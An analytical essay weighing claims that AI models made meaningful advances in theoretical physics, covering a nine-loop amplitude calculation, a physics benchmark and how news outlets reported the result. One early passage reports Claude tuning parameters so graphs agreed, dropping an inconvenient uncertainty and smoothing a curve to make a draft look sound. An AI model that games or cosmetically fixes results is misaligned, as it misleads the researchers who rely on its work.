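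Matthew Schwartz of Harvard worked with Claude Opus 4.5 over the last two weeks of December 2025 and posted the paper on 5 January, before the gluon result. He described the experience in *Vibe physics*, an essay he wrote for Anthropic in March. He wanted to see whether a model could do every step of a real calculation if he supplied only written instructions, as an adviser does with a student. He was not allowed to edit files or paste in his own algebra.

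The problem came from QCD. When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at one value of this number, the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction there. He first asked for the entire paper in one prompt, and every leading model failed "pitifully". He then had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, which Claude worked through one by one. The project took 110 drafts and more than 40 hours of processor time.

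After three days Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft, but much of it was unsound. Claude had adjusted parameters to make graphs agree with each other. In one graph it had dropped an uncertainty it considered too large, then smoothed the curve because it looked uneven. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz took hours to find that error, which Claude fixed after he wrote it a couple of sentences. He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's algebra, which helped, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

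He still considers the finished paper a valuable contribution. It proves a new factorisation theorem, which shows that a complicated prediction can be split into simpler pieces and calculated separately, and makes predictions that experimenters can test. He thinks the work would have taken him three to five months alone. It took two weeks, which is between six and eleven times as fast, and he rounds this to ten.

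Schwartz put the model at the level of a second-year graduate student. At Harvard, he explains, such students get follow-up projects with established methods and a clear end point, because an adviser can easily see where they have gone wrong. The nine-loop amplitude fits most of that description, but by Anthropic's account Claude worked without an adviser who already knew roughly what the answer should look like.

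The progress from December to August is impressive, but part of the difference comes from the problems. When working with Schwartz, Claude could make a wrong graph look right by smoothing it. At nine loops, a wrong coefficient usually makes the equations contradict each other, so a model that tends to declare success too early does much better there.

### The criteria side by side

On 7 August 2026, the day von Hippel posted his challenge, Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reported another result that belongs in the comparison. With Claude's help, Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had solved a problem they had been stuck on for ten years, proving an identity between the numbers that describe how a pile of grains or a dense glass jams into a rigid state. Parisi won the 2021 Nobel Prize for work on disordered systems, so the problem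 had clearly received expert attention.

| Criterion | Nine-loop amplitude | Strongest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| New idea from the AI | None; Claude followed published methods | The gluon formula, which GPT-5.2 proposed |
| Difficulty | Open for three years, then solved twice in about a month | The jamming identity, open for ten years |
| Autonomy | Days of work after a one-sentence prompt, by Anthropic's account | A 12-hour proof of the gluon formula, on a problem that humans had prepared |
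| Independent check | Dixon, who took no part in the run | The gluon formula, which its human co-authors tested |
| Interest to physicists | Specialists had named it as a target in advance | Schwartz's prediction, which experiments can test |

The nine-loop result has the best claim to be first if candidates are judged on autonomy and independent checking. No earlier candidate combined a long calculation with so little reported supervision and a check by an outside specialist. Anyone could also use the same model soon afterwards, whereas OpenAI proved the gluon formula with a model that outsiders could not try. But the claim of autonomy still depends on a company's description of its own run.

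The nine-loop amplitude is clearly less novel than the gluon formula. It may also have been less difficult than the jamming identity, although the number of years a problem goes unsolved is only a rough measure of difficulty, as von Hippel found with his own challenge.

The result's interest to physicists is the hardest part of the claim to judge. Unlike Schwartz's calculation, the nine-loop amplitude doesn't apply to real collisions. But Volovich and von Hippel had named nine loops as a goal in advance, when they had no result to promote. That matters a good deal for a claim of a first, because otherwise the people who obtain a result can decide afterwards that it was important. Siegel, unlike Hsu and Lupsasca, was also describing work he had not taken part in.

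The headline could defensibly have claimed that Claude was the first AI to carry out, largely by itself, a calculation that specialists had publicly asked for but not yet managed. That is still a first, but a much narrower one than the first meaningful success in theoretical physics.

### Fifty problems in October

The test that Suvrat Raju and his colleagues released in October shows how unusual the nine-loop run was. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 50 problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result. Calculating the ninth loop is the same kind of work. Most contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

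In one problem, the model has to find the Page time of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The Page time is roughly when information begins to come out as the object evaporates. Raju and others had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and the test problem uses four. Given a terse question, the model has to recognise which paper is relevant, adapt the equations, solve them numerically while handling the points where they diverge, and give a number. This took Raju about a day.

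Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, much the same mistake Claude had made with Schwartz's central formula in December. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas correctly.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
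| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | About $1.80, on a subscription |

Each model was tested only once, so small differences mean little. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, one of them would get all three extra problems by chance about a quarter of the time. The similarity of the two middle columns is more surprising. A human would have to look up the background paper to understand the notation in some of the problems, while the models had evidently memorized much of that literature.

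According to Kagan-Kans, the leading models solved about 60% of the problems in a preliminary round that Raju presented in September. Astra then reached nearly 90%, and 98% once the contributors had corrected their own answers, so about four or five of the 50 expert answers were wrong. Others could be wrong too, because the organisers had no reason to recheck problems where Astra and the expert agreed. One of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, but Google's model came third, so the results show no obvious favouritism.

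The only problem Astra failed asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involves some play on the question's wording. The organisers kept the problem because researchers often have slightly imprecise data and need to bend a rule to see what lies behind it.

These results make Anthropic's account of the nine-loop run easier to believe, because they come from physicists outside the company and show models doing the same kind of work from a single prompt. They don't show that models can sustain that work for days. For an ordinary problem in the test, models had two processors for at most eight hours, or 16 processor-hours, while Claude's direct calculation of the amplitude used about 16,000. That thousandfold difference in scale is a better reason to call the nine-loop run exceptional than the individual steps, which were no longer exceptional by October.

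### Whether AI has made a discovery

Chandra and colleagues write that autonomous agents have "not achieved a notable breakthrough" in theoretical physics, then cite the nine-loop amplitude as an example of an AI agent solving a well-defined problem by itself. The paper has 35 authors, most of them physicists who contributed problems. Their assessment is compatible with Siegel's if a success is meaningful when specialists wanted the answer, but not if it has to change how physicists think about nature.

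The organisers explain the gap by noting that calculation comes late in research. Before physicists have the kind of problem the models solve so well, they must construct a theory, find a good question to ask about it, and turn that question into something they can calculate. Good researchers who find a problem too hard also switch to a simpler one that is still interesting, and in the organisers' experience current models are poor at this. When asked for new problems, the models dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The organisers say that they have not measured any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

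Schwartz's later work with Claude supports them. For *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited it, and Claude found connections between his exact calculations and ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but of little scientific interest until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

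The closest thing to a measurement is *OpenProblemBench* (October 2026), a collection of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra again came first, with an average solve rate of 14%, or about 11 or 12 problems. The larger openly available models managed 5.5% to 6.7%. The drop from 98% to 14% is what one would expect if models are much better at extending known results than at settling open questions. But a team of four other models graded the answers without reference solutions, and Oppenheim's experience with Gemini suggests that such graders may be too generous. Still, even five or six correct solutions to previously unsolved problems would have been astonishing a year earlier.

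For a November article, Kagan-Kans interviewed Raju and half a dozen other theoretical physicists, who agreed that AI was already transforming their work. Juan Maldacena said that many colleagues now use it for "calculations that in the past were maybe too long", which describes the ninth loop well. A Turkish physicist reported on X in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of algebra. Raju thinks the models have reached the ceiling for well-defined calculations that people can do, leaving only open research to ask them about.

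None of this amounts to a major discovery about nature. 虎嗅网 wrote on 30 November that AI had made no generally recognised major discovery in physics, and put physics six to twelve months behind mathematics. Kenneth Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a *New York Times* article in Russian translation, also distinguishes physics from mathematics. The Russian site's headline calls AI powerless in physics, which is inconsistent with the figure of 49 out of 50.

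OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows why difficulty alone does not make a result a discovery in this sense. The proof runs to 1,147 pages and was far harder than the nine-loop amplitude, yet according to 虎嗅网, physicists saw it as giving a firm basis to something they already assumed. Mathematicians can count that as a triumph because the statement was open until it was proved, but physicists who have relied on it for decades will go on calculating as before.

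The same article also mentions a researcher who says he developed a new approach to quantum gravity in long exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. If it were right, it would matter far more than another loop in N=4 theory. Dixon needed two weeks to confirm Claude's amplitude, but nobody knows yet what would confirm the quantum gravity proposal. No experiment can test it at present and no program can check it, and 虎嗅网 notes that observing quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond current technology.

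## News reports from Istanbul to Beijing

The news reports about the nine-loop amplitude rely on very few texts. Most Chinese journalists worked from von Hippel's guest post and Dixon's comments on the result, while Sabah worked from Siegel's column. Only 韩, who spoke to Song He, clearly interviewed a specialist. So when several outlets give the same price or quote the same sentence from Dixon, they provide only one piece of evidence about the computation. The reports are more useful for showing how the facts changed on their way to general readers.

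### The first report

新智元's article appeared on the Chinese news portal ifeng at 11:36 on 26 September, Beijing time, nine and a half hours after von Hippel's blog post. It has more facts than any of the later reports, and the most excited tone. The headline translates roughly as "Claude breaks a physics world record! It takes on a nine-loop problem based on Yang Chen-Ning's theory". Yang, who died in October 2025 at 103, was China's most famous physicist. He and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954, and the Standard Model of particle physics rests on it. Claude's calculation has a real but distant connection to their work, since it uses the N=4 version of the theory, which other physicists constructed in 1977.

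新智元 also wrongly calls any higher-order calculation in Yang's theory an extreme challenge for the human brain. One-loop calculations in Yang–Mills theory are textbook exercises, and the most famous of them, which showed that the strong force gets weaker at short distances, dates from 1973. Only the very high loop orders are out of reach for nearly everyone.

The article describes the physicists as victims of 截胡, a mahjong term for claiming the winning tile just before another player can. The term fits Cranmer's complaint about being scooped, but it fits Dixon's group less well because they had not found a way to the ninth loop.

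The article also changes von Hippel's story a little. 新智元 presents him as one more sceptic who thought his field was safe, and quotes his remark that it is special. In the August post, he had made that claim knowingly and was "willing to take the risk". 新智元 then says his jaw dropped when Anthropic's physicists contacted him, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of being mostly unsurprised.

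The 新智元 article first breaks down the cost correctly, with $100 covering only the processor time for the direct calculation. The next paragraph says that $100 and one prompt were enough to break through the ceiling of theoretical physics. The full cost was at least ten times that amount.

新智元 compares the result to AlphaGo's first win against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which amazed people because Go had seemed to need human intuition. Deep Blue would have been a better comparison, since Claude solved a huge system of equations by a published method. The article calls N=4 super-Yang-Mills a "toy model" but adds that it is still a long way from explaining dark matter and antimatter, which wrongly suggests that physicists are developing it for that purpose.

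### The Chinese team and GPT-6

新智元 deserves credit for reporting Song He's result at all, and for noticing that his group had published first. But it wrote in a subheading that the Chinese team reached nine loops "by relying on GPT-6", while the text underneath gives Dixon's much more modest description of the model's part in the work.

韩's interview came out five days later in *China Science Daily*, under a headline that credits "a new method and AI", in that order. Song He stressed to 韩 that his two students had not simply used AI and ready-made tools. The Chinese Academy of Sciences oversees the newspaper and employs Song He, so the newspaper had its own reason to emphasise the people. Its article was still fair to the competition, stating near the top that Anthropic had a complete function, whereas the Beijing group had only symbols. 新智元 had called the Beijing data the "core skeleton"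 of the amplitude, which is a good image but doesn't tell readers that Claude's result was more complete in this respect.

### Two financial outlets

The business news outlet Yicai took a calmer approach on 27 September in *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* ("From a physics problem to the Goldbach conjecture, leading AI companies push faster into frontier science", 2026). China National Radio also carried the article on its website. The first third is about the amplitude. Yicai explains that the theory is an idealised one for testing methods. It gives the correct price for each route, attributes the figures to Anthropic, and reports that Dixon had considered a direct nine-loop calculation too hard and was surprised that Claude managed one.

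According to 新智元, Dixon said that the real shock would come on the day when language models start proposing new physical principles before humans do. Yicai's article shortens this to say that the truly groundbreaking thing is AI "beginning to propose new physical principles and insights". Because Chinese verbs have no tense and Yicai leaves out the words "one day", a reader can easily take the sentence to mean that this has already begun, when Dixon meant that it had not.

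Yicai was more careful about Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Its headline suggests that AI had made progress on the conjecture, but the article spends three paragraphs explaining that an anonymous user had used GPT-6 Astra to prove a much weaker statement, with a larger class of numbers in place of the primes. It also mentions an open letter of 11 September in which 25 Fields medallists objected to companies treating open problems as a measure of their models, at the expense of understanding and proper credit. None of the other reports discussed here connects the letter to the amplitude, though the objection bears directly on a calculation that Volovich had proposed as a benchmark.

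The next evening, a financial website published 金融界's *Claude完成平面N=4超杨-米尔斯理论六粒子散射振幅九圈计算，刷新人类纪录* (2026). According to a notice at the end, the article was generated by AI from third-party data and is not investment advice. It cites no other source, but it very probably combines the two earlier articles, because its wording is very close to theirs. Its passage about Yang and its mention of 30 billion terms match 新智元's article, and its sentence about Dixon's surprise matches Yicai's almost word for word.

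新智元 had written that such calculations "can be called" an extreme challenge for the human brain, which is obviously a journalist's flourish. 金融界's generated article said people have "long regarded" them as one, which turns the exaggeration into a claim about what people believe and makes it sound better established than it did two days earlier. The article also dropped the explanation, included in both of its apparent sources, that N=4 super-Yang-Mills is a test model. It dropped the fact that Claude followed methods Dixon and his collaborators had developed, and mentions Dixon only as the physicist who checked the answer.

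### A record twelve years old

*Science and Technology Daily* published the best short account on 29 September. 张 names the model, describes the bootstrap as eliminating candidate functions, gives the price of each route and the total, and says where to find the files. The article also calls N=4 super-Yang-Mills a simplified model and warns that physicists have not yet examined the details of the method themselves. No other report covered here gives such a clear warning, although the Russian site SecurityLab also discussed the limits of the checks.

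The editorial note under 张's article wrongly praises AI for breaking a record that had stood for 12 years. The record was three years old. 张 correctly reports that Dixon's team took 12 years to get from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and the writer of the note evidently mistook the length of that effort for the age of the record.

By the correct dates, specialists advanced five loops in 12 years, or one every 2.4 years on average. The longest wait was the four years between the seventh loop and the eighth. A ninth loop in 2026 was therefore roughly on schedule. Keeping to that schedule is impressive when every loop makes the problem many times larger, but Claude did not break a long deadlock, contrary to what the note implies.

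The rest of the note is more sober. It points out that AI discovered no new physics and worked within a framework humans had provided. It calls AI a powerful partner that does not yet pose new questions or create new models. That description is accurate here, but more debatable in general after GPT-5.2's gluon formula.

SecurityLab handled the record better than Sabah, which describes the ninth loop as beyond human power. SecurityLab's headline of 28 September says that Claude had gone beyond the "former limit" of human calculations, and the word "former" presents eight loops as a record that someone could break.

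### Why no experiment can test the amplitude

Sabah's report of 30 September is eight sentences long. It attributes the result to "an AI system based on large language models" and doesn't name Claude, Anthropic or the theory. It says the development will allow physicists to make far more precise predictions, which they can compare with experimental data.

No experiment can test this amplitude, because nobody can collide the particles it describes. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills, all particles are massless, and each gluon comes with partner particles that no one has observed in nature. The theory has no quarks, and its force is equally strong at all distances, so it never binds particles into protons. A physicist at the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons, could calculate Claude's function for any u, v and w but would have no measurement to compare it with.

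The two theories do overlap a little, which may be why the mistake is so easy to make. At one loop, physicists can calculate the contribution of a gluon circulating in the loop by starting from the N=4 result and correcting for the extra particles:

gluon = (gluon + 4 fermions + 3 scalars) − 4 × (fermion + scalar) + scalar.

The first bracket is the full set of particles in N=4 super-Yang-Mills, and the other terms cancel every contribution except the gluon's. "Fermion" and "scalar" stand for the two kinds of partner particle, with each scalar here counting as a pair. This form makes the calculation easier because the first bracket is symmetric and therefore simple. The method works at one loop because only one kind of particle goes round the loop. With more loops, different kinds meet inside the same diagram, and their contributions don't separate as cleanly. At nine loops, no known set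 of corrections would turn Claude's amplitude into a prediction for real gluons.

Even a nine-loop amplitude in QCD would not help experimenters much. If each loop changed a prediction by a tenth as much as the previous one, the ninth would change it by about one part in a billion. Uncertainties in the rates of collisions that produce several sprays of particles are typically several percent. Real QCD would probably do worse, because its series does not converge and at some point additional loops stop improving the answer.

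On a more charitable reading, "the development" in Sabah's sentence could mean AI's new ability to do loop calculations, which physicists might use for theories that do describe nature. That would be a reasonable hope, but the report presents it as a consequence of the result. A reader who doesn't know which theory Claude worked in can't notice the difference. The Chinese reports that called the theory a simplified or idealised model did not make this mistake. In Sabah's report, leaving out the theory's name did more harm than saving a few words could justify.

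韩 found a good way to explain to general readers why physicists study such a theory. Specialists call it "the hydrogen atom of the 21st century" because hydrogen was simple enough for physicists to learn quantum mechanics from before they tackled more complicated atoms. The comparison has a weakness that matters for Sabah's claim, because hydrogen exists and physicists could check their early quantum theory against the light it gives off.

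Sabah reported "thousands" of complicated terms, but Claude's amplitude has billions. This is a rare example of a report making the problem sound too easy.

### What the reports left out

| | 新智元, 26 Sept | Yicai, 27 Sept | 金融界, 28 Sept | 张, 29 Sept | Sabah, 30 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent source | Guest post; Dixon's comments; posts on X | Anthropic; Dixon's comments | Probably 新智元 and Yicai | Anthropic; Dixon's comments | Siegel's column |
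| AI named | Claude, Fable 5.1 | Claude | Claude | Claude, Fable 5.1 | No |
| Theory | Named as a toy model | Named as an idealised model | Named without explanation | Named as a simplified model | Not named |
| Cost | $1,000–2,000 per route, then "$100" | $1,000–2,000 per route | A few thousand dollars | $1,000–2,000 per route; a few thousand in total | Not given |
| Human role | One prompt; published methods | No continuous involvement; experts' methods | One prompt; little involvement | One prompt and progress reports; published methods | Not mentioned |
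| Verifier | Dixon | Dixon | Dixon | Dixon | Not mentioned |
| Payment to von Hippel | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Song He's result | Reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Main error | $100 as the price of the whole result | Ambiguous version of Dixon's remark | Exaggeration presented as general opinion | Record called 12 years old, in the editorial note | Predictions for experiments |

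All five reports left out Anthropic's payment to von Hippel, and four left out Song He's group, though the guest post mentioned both.

Leaving out the payment to von Hippel probably did less harm, though it sounds worse. Yicai and 金融界 don't mention him, and 张 mentions him only as the person who set the challenge. Their readers learn that Anthropic announced the result, so they can allow for the company's interest without knowing about a freelance writer's fee. The omission matters more in 新智元's article, because von Hippel is one of its main characters and readers may take his role as independent confirmation.

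Leaving out Song He changes the meaning of the story, because readers who have never heard of his group will conclude that humans couldn't have reached nine loops. The omission is particularly odd in 张's case, because 张's newspaper is based in the same city as Song He's institute, and 新智元 had reported Song He's result three days earlier. The most likely explanation is that 张 was summarising a company announcement that was mainly about Claude.

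### Where the story did not go

No major international news outlet or science magazine appears to have published its own report on the nine-loop amplitude in the weeks after the announcement. Siegel's column in Big Think is the closest thing to general coverage in English. Apart from that column, English-speaking readers would have learned about the amplitude mainly from Anthropic or from von Hippel's or Woit's blog.

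Science magazines were interested in AI results at the time. On 8 September, *Quanta Magazine* ran an article about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. *Scientific American* had also covered an earlier result on prime numbers by an unreleased version of Claude, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. That result was related to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved. The magazine made clear in the headline and again in the opening paragraph that Claude had not proved the hypothesis, and then explained the real advance. None of the reports on the amplitude were as careful about what readers might conclude from a headline.

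Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis both carry million-dollar prizes, so editors don't have to persuade readers that the problems are important. The amplitude has no prize and no familiar name outside China, and explaining why physicists want a ninth loop takes several paragraphs. It also came less than three weeks after the Navier–Stokes article, and one more loop in a theory that doesn't describe real particles must have seemed minor by comparison.

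Von Hippel would have been an obvious choice to cover it for a magazine, but most magazines would be reluctant to commission a news article about a company from someone that company had just paid.

The lack of magazine coverage mattered because a reporter with a few days to spend on the story would normally have called outside specialists and could have asked Anthropic for the logs. Song He's work got at least one proper interview, but nobody seems to have reported on Claude's run in comparable depth. The claim that Claude worked for days with almost no help therefore reached readers in several countries without any journalist having tested it.
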